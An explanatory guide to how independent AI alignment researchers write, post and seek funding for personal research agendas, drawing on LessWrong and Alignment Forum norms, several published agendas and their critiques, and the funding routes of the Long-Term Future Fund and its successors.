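# Publishing a personal research agenda as an independent AI alignment researcher

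## What a personal research agenda is and why independent researchers publish one

AI alignment is the study of how to make powerful AI systems act as people intend. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities or nonprofit institutes. Some, called independent researchers, have no employer or supervisor and live on individual grants. They have to choose their own problem, decide how to approach it, and persuade someone to pay for the months it will take.

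A personal research agenda is a public document in which one researcher explains which problems they will work on, why those problems matter, how they will approach them and what success would look like. Most authors post theirs on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better and that now carries much writing about AI. Some also appear on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment research that the LessWrong team runs.

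LessWrong's *Research Agendas* tag page lists Charlie Steiner's "New year, new research agenda post" from January 2022 and Alex Altair's "My research agenda in agent foundations" from June 2023. Nicholas / Heather Kross posted "My AI Alignment Research Agenda and Threat Model, right now (May 2023)", and five weeks later "My Central Alignment Priority (2 July 2023)". Including dates in the titles is sensible because authors revise these plans often, and a reader who finds one two years later should not assume that its author still believes it.

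### What a personal agenda is not

LessWrong's definition of the tag is broader than the definition above. It covers areas that individuals or groups are working on or would like somebody else to work on. The tag therefore includes Altair's plan, institutes' programmes, summaries of other people's agendas and a 2009 appeal to support stem cell research. It can't be used to count personal agendas, but it shows what they get confused with.

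In a personal research agenda, the author commits to doing the work. A list of topics, such as Richard Ngo's "Some conceptual alignment research projects" of August 2022, suggests projects for other people, and its author need not pursue any of them. An agenda also differs from a research paper, which reports finished work. Readers can check a paper's proof or rerun its experiment, but with an agenda they mostly have only the author's reasons to check.

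A grant application overlaps with an agenda much more, but the applicant writes to one funder, usually in private, and asks for a sum of money over a stated period. An application can also be public. A researcher using the name PabloAMC posted two full applications on LessWrong, one in November 2021 for a Future of Life Institute postdoctoral grant and one in January 2022 for an Open Philanthropy grant.

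Institutes publish agendas too. The best-known early example is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that met four criteria. Each problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress, and uncrowded. It also had to help with building aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones, and be something that people could not safely leave for later AI systems to solve. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" to reliable software but left it out because an active community already studied it.

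Six topics remained, and one of them shows how specific an agenda can get. In the standard theory of ideal learning, due to Ray Solomonoff, the learner sits outside its environment and predicts what it will observe next. A real AI system, however, is a physical part of the world it is learning about. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to define the learning problem for such a system, including which possible worlds it should consider, given that each must contain the system itself, and how to score its guesses. They had no answer, but they stated precisely what was missing and had a reason to think it mattered.

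A lone researcher could use all four filters, and the habit of explaining omissions is worth copying too. But MIRI has a staff, so a reader can accept its agenda without knowing which employee will take which problem, and the programme can outlast any one of them. A personal agenda depends on one person, so the reader has to judge the plan and the person together, and a good problem isn't enough if the researcher has no way to approach it.

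Funders also publish research agendas, in which they describe the work they want and wait for researchers to come forward. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) introduced the list for a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with over £15 million from governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropists. The list covers eleven areas, including computational complexity theory, cognitive science, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) and AI control. Hilton explained that the fund deliberately picked areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. A personal agenda instead starts with the researcher, who describes the work and then waits for funding. A researcher who needs funding might look at a list like this first, and can write a plan that falls within one of its areas.

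### How the two forums work for an author

Anyone can open a LessWrong account in under a minute, but moderators review every new user's first post or comment and reject some, with feedback. They look for a clear introduction, some awareness of what others have already argued, and signs that the author wrote for this audience instead of pasting in an essay from a personal blog. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard because there are so many of them.

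This makes a personal agenda close to the hardest first post a person could choose, because it is long, it is about AI, and nobody knows the author. The moderators suggest that people with a half-formed idea use one of the site's open threads, where the bar is much lower, to ask whether anyone has already covered it.

LessWrong has tightened its rules on AI-written text. Since March 2026, it has required authors to put such text in visibly marked blocks, including any human draft that a model has substantially rewritten. Software scores the rest of each post for AI writing and automatically rejects any post above a threshold, even if an established user wrote it. Authors may still use a model for light editing, or to find facts and develop arguments that they then put into their own words. The rules for newcomers are stricter and slightly unclear. An older policy page still bars first-time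 writers from using any AI text, while the March announcement only warns that a first post made up largely of marked blocks will probably fail review. The safe course is therefore to use no AI text in a first agenda.

The moderators made the rule because they want a post to work as testimony. If a reader asks why the author is confident about a claim, the author should be able to answer, and not discover on rereading that the confidence came from a model. This matters more for agendas than for most posts, because a funder who reads an agenda to judge its author needs the confidence in it to be the author's own.

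After a post is published, LessWrong moderators give it "Frontpage" status if it is broadly relevant to the site's interests, likely to stay useful, and written to explain rather than persuade. Every other post is a "Personal blogpost", which the home page shows only to readers who have chosen to see that category. The home page ranks recent posts by age and karma, the site's term for a post's score, so votes affect how long a post stays visible. An upvote means "I want to see more of this", and votes from users with more karma of their own count for more. The site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

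An author can learn little from a post's score, because readers get a single vote on posts, rather than the separate votes on quality and agreement they get on comments. A low score may mean that readers doubt the plan, that they found the prose hard to read, or that few of them saw it. The author has to read the comments to learn which.

The Alignment Forum is much more closed. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members (the number may have changed since) can post there without review, and only they and the site's administrators can promote other people's posts. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member. The administrators usually wait until several members are excited about a person's work.

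A non-member can get a post onto the AI Alignment Forum in two ways. The first is to post on LessWrong, which many Forum members read, and any member who likes the post can promote it. The second is to submit directly to the Forum, which immediately publishes the post on LessWrong, and reviewers decide within three days whether to accept it for the Forum too. If they reject it, the author gets at least a one-sentence explanation. An author whose post reaches the Forum can join the discussion of it there. Every Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, with an omega symbol and a second karma score that counts only votes from people entitled to vote on Forum content.

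Some users dislike the arrangement. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a LessWrong user accepted that there should be a bar for membership but complained that outsiders can't see how the administrators apply it, and suspected that they were missing people who deserved to be members. Someone involved in setting up the Forum replied that almost all the researchers they consulted had refused to take part in an open online forum because they expected the quality to be poor. Both points seem right. Restricted membership is why the experts take part, but it also leaves unknown authors guessing how to get in.

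Early users of the Forum wanted to read about research plans nearly as much as results. During the Forum's trial period, its team asked 34 of them how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two and 5 meant a third of everything they saw. Good informal discussion of research methods and of why people pursue particular agendas scored 4.1, compared with 4.4 for new theoretical research and 4.2 for new machine learning research. The respondents were a small group of enthusiasts, and the survey is years old.

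### Wentworth's argument

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth took up the question of why independent alignment researchers should need to publish a strategy, when chemists can mostly just do chemistry. He was then 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and set his own agenda.

He first defines "independent", which in the narrow sense means self-employed. He cares more about a broader sense, in which the researcher has no template and must work out alone what to do and how to be useful. Someone who does a mentor's project on a personal grant is independent only in the narrow sense.

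Wentworth calls alignment preparadigmatic, which means that its researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods, standards of success or a way to frame the questions. If the existing framings are not good enough, somebody has to come up with better ones, and a person with no commitment to a senior researcher's programme is well placed to try. But that person cannot simply adopt an existing agenda, so they need their own view of what the key problems are and which tools might work on them.

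This freedom has a drawback, which Wentworth illustrates with a passage from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, on optics before Newton. With no common body of belief to rely on, each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Writers could choose their experiments fairly freely, but they spent as much effort answering rival schools as studying light. Wentworth expects the same of alignment. An alignment researcher with an unfamiliar framing will lose readers without explaining why the problem matters, whereas researchers in a settled field can skip this because their readers already accept the reasons.

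The researcher therefore has to explain in writing why they chose these problems, why these tools look promising, what results they expect and where the work should lead. Much of this will rest on intuition, and Wentworth advises describing how the intuition actually arose, without trying to research every claim thoroughly. He thinks the field needs such explanations to reach a shared paradigm. The author needs them sooner, because other researchers cannot usefully criticise a framing they do not follow, and a grantmaker is unlikely to fund one. The author needs what is usually called legibility, which is how easily an outsider can see that a plan and its author are sound. Wentworth had in mind the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers have since shut it, as they announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but any funder faces the same difficulty with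 an unfamiliar plan from an unfamiliar person.

The conclusion about writing is the strongest part of this argument because it assumes only that readers do not already share the author's framing, which is plainly true for many independent researchers. The step from "the field needs new framings" to "the field needs independents" is weaker. Soares and Fallenstein worked on poorly understood problems from inside an institute, and they too explained their choices at length. Wentworth is also describing a path that worked for him, which is little evidence of how often it works.

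The premise is now less true of some areas of alignment than of others. In 2021 Wentworth called alignment largely "a problem which hasn't happened yet", involving technology that nobody had invented. In 2025 the UK fund's list included benchmark design, interpretability and methods for training models after their initial training, all areas in which researchers run experiments on existing systems. Researchers in these areas can rely on shared methods and give a shorter justification for their work. Wentworth's description still fits his own subject, the theory of agency.

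Independent researchers publish an agenda to attract funding, get criticism, and clarify their own thinking. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among people entering the field is having no model of what the main obstacles are or how their work would help. Writing an agenda makes that gap harder to overlook. Seeking funding can conflict with seeking criticism, because an author who wants a grant will be somewhat tempted to hide the doubtful steps that critics should be able to see easily.

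The main objection to publishing an agenda is that newcomers often do it too early, before they have any result to show that the problem is tractable or the approach is new. Wentworth himself quotes Adam Shimi's remark that most people who choose a direction "no one else has tried" end up taking the most obvious one, which everyone has tried.

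## Writing the agenda and getting useful criticism

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth recommends that newcomers start from two "Hamming questions": what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? The name refers to Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who ate lunch with the chemists and asked them what the important problems in their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on, and later why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important.

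An author should work out the answers before choosing a plan, because an argument found afterward does nothing to improve it. Wentworth tells newcomers to set aside whatever clever idea they arrived with and start from a blank page. Before writing the May 2023 agenda, Kross spent about a day thinking through alignment from scratch, and admitted that earlier reading had biased the result.

### The parts in order

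Most of the structure below comes from Wentworth. After the Hamming questions, the author names the bottleneck, the obstacle holding the field back, and explains how the planned work would help remove it. "Alignment is hard" is too vague to count as a bottleneck because no particular work follows from it.

The agenda next explains the intuitions behind the approach. Readers will want to know why the author might succeed where others have not, and Wentworth suggests using knowledge that few others in the field have. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. If an idea needs only programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone reads, he would still write it up, but he wouldn't be surprised if somebody had already done it.

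Wentworth asks for examples at almost every point, starting at the beginning of a post, before the general explanation. Even readers with a strong technical background skip dense mathematics. Examples also help critics, who can't easily say that an abstract claim is false until they know what it would mean in a specific case.

The author then sketches the half of the work they are not doing. A theorist describes an experiment that could test the ideas, and an experimenter describes the theory behind the experiments. After that, the author describes what success would look like, including what people would use the results for.

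The last part, what would make the author stop, is not from Wentworth, but Thane Ruthenis included a version of it in the agenda below. A stopping condition helps critics see where to direct their objections, and it is much easier to write before the author has spent two years on the plan.

The agenda has to be short enough that strangers will finish it. LessWrong compares a new user's first post to a university application and asks for clear, succinct arguments. Ruthenis, by then an established user, posted an overview that takes eleven minutes to read, then put the technical detail into four more posts over the next four days.

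### A worked example: Ruthenis

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, published in September 2025, gives an unusual answer to the Hamming questions. He thinks humanity has too little time and too few competent people to solve alignment directly, so he wants to build a different tool that could get humanity out of trouble. The tool is a world-model, a representation of how the world works, with no agent attached to act on it. People would study it roughly as they would a vast codebase and extract knowledge such as how to enhance adult intelligence or align an AI.

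People understand complicated things in layers. They break a body into organs and organs into cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has this layered structure. A program that compressed a large, varied dataset as far as possible would have to use that structure, because the shortest description contains no repetition.

The compressed result might still be as unreadable as the inside of a neural network. To prevent this, Ruthenis would measure its length in a human-readable language, such as Python. The program might get a shorter result by using its own language, but it would first have to define that language in Python. He expects the shortest definitions to form a chain of simple steps that a person could follow.

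He divides the work into three subproblems and reports how far he has got with each:

- **Learning abstractions.** This means getting from, say, the molecules of a cell to the concept of the cell. He considers the theory well developed.
- **Recognizing a known abstraction in new data.** The front page of a news site, for example, describes different events each day. He thinks he understands this conceptually but has not formalized it.
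- **Preparing the data.** Each of the first two problems seems to need a solution to the other, so the program must find a way to slice raw data that lets learning begin. He calls this "basically greenfield".

These status notes are worth copying because they let a critic see which part Ruthenis thinks is nearly finished, and is therefore worth attacking, and which part mostly needs ideas.

The overview does less well on two of Wentworth's points. Most of the examples come after the abstractions they illustrate, and Ruthenis proposes no early experiment. He could have based one on the glider he mentions, a pattern that travels across the grid in a simple simulation called Conway's Game of Life. A prototype that took in recordings of the game and produced a readable definition of a glider would be modest evidence for the approach, and failure would be informative too.

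His stopping condition is also vague. He says he might curtail the agenda if making the world-model safe proves harder than he expects, but he does not say how much harder. He later split the plan into five steps and named two that could fail. Proving that the algorithm only builds a world-model might require the general theory of agents that he hoped to avoid, and making it run in a reasonable time might take an insight as large as deep learning. He also gave a 50% chance of having the theory he needs within 2027, and 80% by the end of 2028. Readers can check his progress against those dates, but until then they have little evidence besides his own sense of it.

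Ruthenis asked readers for criticism and for money. He offered between $5 and $100, from a $500 pool, for each flaw that changed his mind and each useful paper or idea. He warned that most attempts would earn nothing, because he already knew of many holes, and suggested that critics send a list of one-sentence objections so that he could pick out the promising ones. This saves both sides time. The sums are too small to pay an expert for an afternoon's work, so the bounty mainly signals that he wants to hear objections.

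He wrote that $40,000 would cover a year, that he expected only the Long-Term Future Fund to support him, and that he would be "completely at sea" if anything happened to it. The fund has since run into problems.

### What his readers objected to

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, doubted that anyone could build a good world-model without an agent. There are endless facts to learn, including far more about wrinkles in shirts than any human has ever known, and Byrnes thought that only a system that wants something can decide which are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that the people running the program could choose the data and a human operator could supply the goals.

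Another commenter, who came from program induction, the field that studies how to infer programs from data, thought the plan would require revolutionizing or even completely solving that field. Ruthenis answered that any ambitious project sounds impossible when described in the wrong field's terms, just as travelling at 120 km/h would have looked like a horse-breeding problem before cars. The commenter was not persuaded, replying that program induction researchers already used neural networks and layered representations, and asked which results Ruthenis had that they lacked. Without an answer, the goal looked to the commenter like a distant point on "a nearly blank map".

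This was the best objection in the thread, because an agenda most needs to explain what edge its author has. Ruthenis welcomed it, but then decided that explaining his edge in public might be unwise and promised to reply privately. He asked the commenter to post their impressions afterwards, so that later readers would have some idea of how convincing his reasons were. That was considerate, but the commenter's impressions would be much less useful to readers than the reasons themselves.

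A shorter exchange was just as useful. One reader pointed out that some short Python programs are very hard to understand, so the plan seems to assume that the universe never requires such programs. Ruthenis agreed that some of his hope rested on this assumption. In two comments, they had identified a premise on which much of the plan depends, and anyone who doubts that premise now has a reason to doubt the agenda.

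Another critic argued that computing power grows much faster than the supply of researchers, so labs will scale up unreadable AI long before anyone finishes a readable one. Ruthenis replied that his method would automate almost everything except the final reading. The critic also hoped that potential funders would not think the ultimate goal was likely to be achieved. An author who seeks both money and criticism in one post should expect comments like this.

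In these exchanges Ruthenis mostly defended the plan. When a reader flatly denied that people can interpret their own world-models, he admitted he should have anticipated the objection and dealt with it more thoroughly, but he kept the claim. His profile page lists 33 comments on the overview and only two on the post about preparing the data, the subproblem for which he had the fewest ideas. An author who badly needs help with one part should probably describe that part in the overview.

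### The contrast with Kross

Kross's May 2023 agenda opens with a threat model, an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In this account, an AI far smarter than people might start to take over within as little as 18 months and probably would within ten years. Kross then names two subproblems: how to steer an AI's thinking at all, and what values to steer it towards. The research aims include finding mathematical structures useful for alignment and contributing to Wentworth's theory of abstraction.

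Kross also planned to learn several things, including Wentworth's work, MIRI's work and a good deal of mathematics. Kross listed constraints, including mathematical ability, working memory, mental stamina and money. Money was the only real bottleneck, because with enough of it Kross could work full-time and deal with the other constraints.

A reader could dispute Kross's timeline or choice of subproblems, but would find it much harder to argue that the research would fail, because Kross had not committed to a method. Kross's theory of change was that researching the two subproblems would leave one or both "more-solved", and Kross was "fairly-agnostic about how". Success could be a manual for building a friendly AI, help with somebody else's manual, or any other result that prevents extinction. Kross expected the research to be useful even if the threat model was wrong. Nobody could make an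 objection as specific as the one about Python programs, and Kross later conceded that the ideas were really topics.

Kross's candid list of constraints is still useful because it shows a mentor what to teach. Someone who has already tried one of the research aims can also warn Kross off it. These readers would be helping Kross get started, though, rather than testing the plan. An author in this position might do better to present the post as a study plan and ask for help getting started.

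### Two devices from Armstrong

Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford when he published his 2019 agenda on combining a person's preferences into a single utility function, a mathematical ranking of possible outcomes. Although he wasn't an independent researcher, anyone can copy the two methods he used to invite correction.

Armstrong numbered his agenda version 0.9 and called it a first public draft. He asked for comments that would make it clearer, more rigorous or more practical, and kept editing it as new ideas appeared. He put the chance that this route to safe AI was possible at 10% or more, and the chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches at 95%. He thought the plan had many gaps in implementation but no large conceptual ones, though he added that the organizers of the original Dartmouth conference could have said the same about their plan to develop AI over a summer.

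One exchange tested that judgement. Armstrong began with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to extend these into preferences over all possible worlds. Wei Dai, who has written about the role of philosophy in alignment, objected. Dai valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one, and did not see how machine learning could settle such a hard philosophical question.

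Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged in an earlier section, on connecting symbols in a mind to things in the world, and agreed that machine learning could not yet handle it. This is a substantial concession, because the gap now looks more conceptual than he had suggested. Numbering the sections made it easy to say exactly where the problem lay.

The second device was an "ultra-simplified" version, only a few sentences long, that Armstrong posted later. In one step, he argued that because people understand other minds by instinct and can't easily explain how, engineers must deliberately build that ability into an AI. A commenter called this the weakest part, because the same reasoning would apply to recognizing cats in pictures, where general-purpose methods beat hand-built ones. Armstrong accepted that general-purpose methods might also work for understanding minds, given the right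 data, but thought they would leave human preferences underdefined. Far more people can check a few sentences than will read a very long agenda closely enough to find a step like that.

### Getting experts to reply

Many agendas get no expert reply. Wentworth explains that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because there are too many to read and partly because explaining what is wrong with one takes work. Silence is therefore weak evidence against a plan, since an expert may have looked and been unimpressed, or no expert may have looked.

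He recommends messaging researchers on LessWrong to ask what they think, which he says makes them much more likely to respond. The obvious people to ask are those whose work the agenda builds on or contradicts. It makes sense to ask them to check just one step, since few busy people will agree to review a stranger's whole agenda.

Authors can also start engaging with other researchers before they publish an agenda. Wentworth, crediting Adam Shimi for the advice, recommends reading other people's research and leaving questions, disagreements or attempted summaries in the comments. People often reply, and an author who has done this for a few months will be better known to them when the agenda appears.

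An AI model can serve as a first critic. One user commenting on LessWrong's 2025 policy had asked a model what an alignment researcher of a particular school would think of a draft. The user reported that the post was now much better and still unpublished. This is one anecdote, but the exercise takes little effort and may catch objections an expert would find too obvious to write down.

### What authors hold back

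Some authors leave ideas out because they fear AI companies would use them to build more powerful systems. LessWrong users call such ideas "exfohazardous", meaning they become dangerous when they spread. Ruthenis asked readers to send anything of this kind privately, such as specific ideas for powerful compression algorithms. Kross invited others to take over the research but asked them to disclose the results responsibly.

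The fear is reasonable in Ruthenis's case, because any AI company would be interested in a program that could learn the structure of the world from raw data. When a commenter asked how he would keep it from them, Ruthenis proposed to share the sensitive parts only with people who understood the risk, could keep quiet and would contribute something useful. The commenter replied that the people running OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have said similar things when they started. Byrnes was "grudgingly OK" with such secret work if the researcher had good judgement. Ruthenis thanked him for the vote of confidence, and Byrnes replied that he had not said whether Ruthenis had good judgement.

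Keeping part of an agenda secret makes it hard to evaluate, because whether the plan can work often depends on the hidden part. Readers can't tell whether the author is withholding a dangerous algorithm or doesn't have one. An author who holds something back should at least say what kind of thing it is and which claims depend on it, and could show it to one or two researchers willing to say publicly whether they found it convincing.

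### Using AI to write it

The moderators' replies to the March 2026 announcement clarify how LessWrong applies its rules on AI-written text. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates rough drafts, has a model tidy the transcript, and edits the result. Moderators said this text doesn't need to go in a marked block as long as the model's editing is light. A model may also suggest moving a section or changing a few scattered sentences. If it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs, the text belongs in a block, though code is exempt.

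Nanda asked whether authors could declare that they stood by every word. A moderator said no, because even experienced users had been surprisingly bad at judging whether that was true of their own posts. Authors who rely more heavily on a model but stand behind the text can ask the moderators to check it before publication, and may be allowed to leave out the blocks.

Some authors, such as Kross, also post their agendas on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Its rules on AI-written text are looser than LessWrong's. Under a policy from July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) runs a detector over each post and labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written if the score is high enough. Authors can see the label on a saved draft before they publish, and can dispute it with the moderators. LessWrong might reject an agenda that the EA Forum would only label, so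 following LessWrong's rules is safer for anyone planning to use both sites.

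## Using the agenda to get a grant

For years, much of the advice about funding independent alignment research was about the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 and belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its closure was announced in August 2026. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of about $42,000 each.

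Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who then ran the Long Term Future Fund, were fairly generous when they had money. Between January 2022 and April 2023 they paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, over a third of everything the fund had ever given. They accepted 37.4% of applications, or half of those that passed an initial screening. But when future donations looked uncertain, they put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had cleared their bar, so a good agenda could fail because of when it arrived. Commenters on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) complained that nobody had told the applicants.

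### Habryka's three routes

Wentworth spent about a day on each grant application and usually heard back within about a month. He believed the LTFF's managers kept the form simple because they cared about useful work. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum linkpost of his essay, he warned that they would look "very unkindly" on applicants who tried to sound prestigious instead.

Wentworth also relayed Oliver Habryka's account of three ways to get a grant. Habryka is an LTFF manager and leads the team behind LessWrong. An applicant could explain the project clearly enough for the managers to judge it from the application alone, have someone the managers trusted vouch for them, or have work online that the managers could read.

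Wentworth told newcomers to rely on their online work. Few of them know anyone a grantmaker trusts, and an unfamiliar framing of alignment is hard to make convincing in a short application. But anyone can post, and a grantmaker can learn much more from a year of posts and comments than from one application. A public agenda adds to that record, and writing it is good practice for writing a clear application.

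One commenter on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* had written a fair amount on LessWrong before quitting a job to do research. The LTFF rejected the commenter's application, but it "got forwarded around", and another funder offered a grant a few months later.

### What persuaded the managers

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes 27 grants and includes the fund managers' reasons for making them. One was $60,000 to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application, particularly liked a literature review Shimi had already finished on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave called it an excellent introduction with a useful classification of the reasons people study the subject.

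Shimi planned to go on to define goal-directedness formally, which was the most ambitious part of the plan. The fund paid for the work even though its evaluator, Gleave, doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted. Gleave thought the attempt would still expose hidden assumptions.

Gleave set a fairly high bar for long independent projects, because few people are productive in isolation. It helped that Shimi had a PhD, got about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger of MIRI, and wanted to join an organization eventually. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers, on distributed computing, had only six citations. Gleave did not know that field well enough to judge them and relied mostly on Shimi's recent posts about AI. This is good evidence for Habryka's third route, because the posts counted for more than the peer-reviewed papers.

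Wentworth received $35,000 in the same round to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds would settle on the same high-level concepts. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score. He had a specific plan, but in their summary the managers mostly praised his past work and its influence on leading researchers.

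Josh Jacobson's grant depended more on the plan, and the evaluator had more doubts about it. Jacobson, who was not working on alignment, wanted to research practical ways to keep people who work on humanity's long-term future safe and productive, such as cleaner air and earthquake preparation. Jonas Vollmer liked the detailed ideas and early milestones, and noted that a related project of Jacobson's had seemed to go well.

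But Vollmer suspected the benefits were small. He put the yearly chance of a San Francisco earthquake at about 2%, the expected share of residents killed at 0.03%, and the preventable share of those deaths at 30%. Multiplied, these give about two preventable deaths per million people per year. Jacobson had asked for $106,000. The detailed plan was enough for the committee, which included the LTFF and other funders, to offer half at first and the rest only after a satisfactory progress report at six months.

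The closest thing to a grant for an agenda was the $135,000 that went to the Legal Priorities Project, a young organization whose main output was a research agenda. Daniel Eth skimmed the whole agenda and read a couple of sections closely. He found it clear, thorough without being wordy, and unlikely to put off readers new to the ideas. He was not fully convinced by the project's plan to influence policymakers through legal scholarship, but the quality of the agenda made him hopeful about later work. Two of the people the grant would pay for had written sections that impressed him. Their academic credentials also helped, and many independent researchers lack comparable ones.

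The managers therefore seem to have based most of these decisions on finished work, and a good enough agenda could count as finished work. Vague plans did worse. Asya Bergal, who assessed the think tank Rethink Priorities much as she would several independent researchers, said that the value of two of its three proposed areas depended on details missing from the application. She still recommended a grant, partly because she had found some of the staff's earlier writing useful. All this evidence has a serious gap, because the managers explained only the grants they made, and outsiders can't tell how many people with equally good posts they rejected.

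### Asking for a definite sum

A guest manager once said that the LTFF often funded people to try alignment research for about six months at 70% of what they could earn in industry, then considered further support if they did well. Someone who could earn $120,000 a year in industry would be paid $42,000 for the six months.

The discount was meant to deter people who only wanted easy money, and the managers adjusted it case by case. They would probably have offered less than 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, and might have paid the full amount or more to someone who could earn $50,000. These terms are from the past, and current funders may not use them. The method is still a sensible way to set a figure, because it starts from a period and a salary that the applicant can defend.

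Many applicants find it painful to decide how much money to ask for. In *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, an LTFF grantee described agonizing over the amount for days, despite knowing that most people ask for too little. The grantee then published the full request, including the amount, as a reference for others.

An author who hopes to attract funders through the agenda itself should say in it how much money they need. One LessWrong author posted a set of projects and invited people to get in touch, but didn't include an amount, a funding period or contact details. A reader pointed this out, and added that the unfinished notes marked "TODO" did not inspire confidence and that a prototype would help. The author had thought of the post as a living document, had not expected funders to see it so soon, and had assumed they would send a private message through the site.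 The same reader had also looked through the author's old comments, which made a better impression than the post. A funder might do the same, so a long record of sensible comments can partly make up for a weak post, but the funder still wouldn't know how much money the author needs.

### Why the fund closed

In the EA Funds announcement, one manager gave several reasons for the closure, but warned that the other managers might not agree with all of them. When the LTFF began, few others made grants in AI safety, but several funders now run large programmes. The managers had also found other work they considered more valuable. Finally, this manager doubted that full-time grantmakers could develop deep views of a field while spending so little time doing research or building organizations.

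The most important reason for independent researchers is legal. Most LTFF grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but some of those that most excited the manager did not, including grants to individuals. These grants took disproportionate time and created risk for CEA, and the manager had started to avoid considering some of them. The new fund at EA Funds can still make them, and its staff are working on smoother procedures.

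About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to start the new fund. Much of the $2.8 million was to go through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Applicants who had let the LTFF share their applications did not have to reapply there. People had kept applying to the LTFF almost to the end. Barbush (2026), a self-taught developer with no institution, applied in April and described the project on the EA Forum the same day, hoping for feedback and collaborators.

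### The Transformative AI Fund

The Transformative AI Fund, led full-time by Lowe Lundin, is the LTFF's successor at EA Funds. It mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance. Individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with a new project can apply at any time. Grants will typically be under $150,000, and the team expects few above $300,000.

The fund started with about $1 million. That would pay for about 24 grants of the LTFF's average size, or six of $150,000, so the number of grants it can make depends largely on how much more it raises. In the launch post, EA Funds also argued that the field is short of organizations that can hire people and already has many programmes for training individuals. A researcher who wants to spend a year working alone on a theory problem can apply, but is not quite the applicant the team has in mind.

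A public agenda should still help. The team takes applications from anyone because it hopes to find projects that no funder thought to request, and a personal agenda often describes one. But the LTFF relied heavily on part-time managers who did alignment research or similar work themselves, while Lundin's background is in grantmaking, consulting and venture capital. An applicant would therefore be wise to write at least the opening for a reader who knows AI safety well but has never followed the applicant's particular debate.

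The team has not yet promised a response time and warns that the first few months will be bumpy. It plans to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and later reports will explain some of its choices. Applicants will be able to read these reports much as earlier applicants read the LTFF's.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, is a larger source of money. He expected its first round to give out between $15 million and $25 million. The likely funders included Jaan Tallinn, with $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, with about $5 million. According to *The commons without the tragedy*, by Lightcone Commons, the grants for that round are now decided, and the site has a report on them. A prospective applicant can check the report for independent researchers with similar plans.

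The platform uses multiple evaluators rather than a single committee. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and says how much each project should get before the next one becomes a better use of money. Funders can also rank projects, or rank the evaluators they trust and let them direct the money. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving away. If a researcher needs $60,000 and one of two interested funders has twice the other's budget, that funder pays $40,000 and the other pays $20,000.

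On the new platform, nobody can veto anyone else's grant. LTFF managers, by contrast, combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus, as they explained in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). An unusual agenda might have a better chance on the new platform, because it needs to convince only one evaluator with enough money to fund it.

Getting that evaluator's attention may be difficult. Habryka wants thousands of applications, and tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start. Fifty hours for 1,000 applications is three minutes each. Evaluators may skip applications outside their expertise. Before they read any, they see the platform staff's ratings of one to five stars. They also see a score from Pangram, software that detects AI-written text, so anyone who followed LessWrong's rules when writing an agenda has reason to follow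 them here too.

Evaluators can recommend people who never applied, so visible work is at least as useful as it was at the LTFF. Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have agreed to evaluate. All three have a long history with LessWrong or MIRI, so they are more likely than most grantmakers to have come across an agenda posted on LessWrong. This favors people who already write for that audience. A commenter on the LTFF's closure pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

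The application in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* is short. Its four required sections cover what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. An agenda already covers the first, so the applicant can summarize it and link to the full version. Applicants can edit the application after they submit it, for example to add a result or respond to a criticism.

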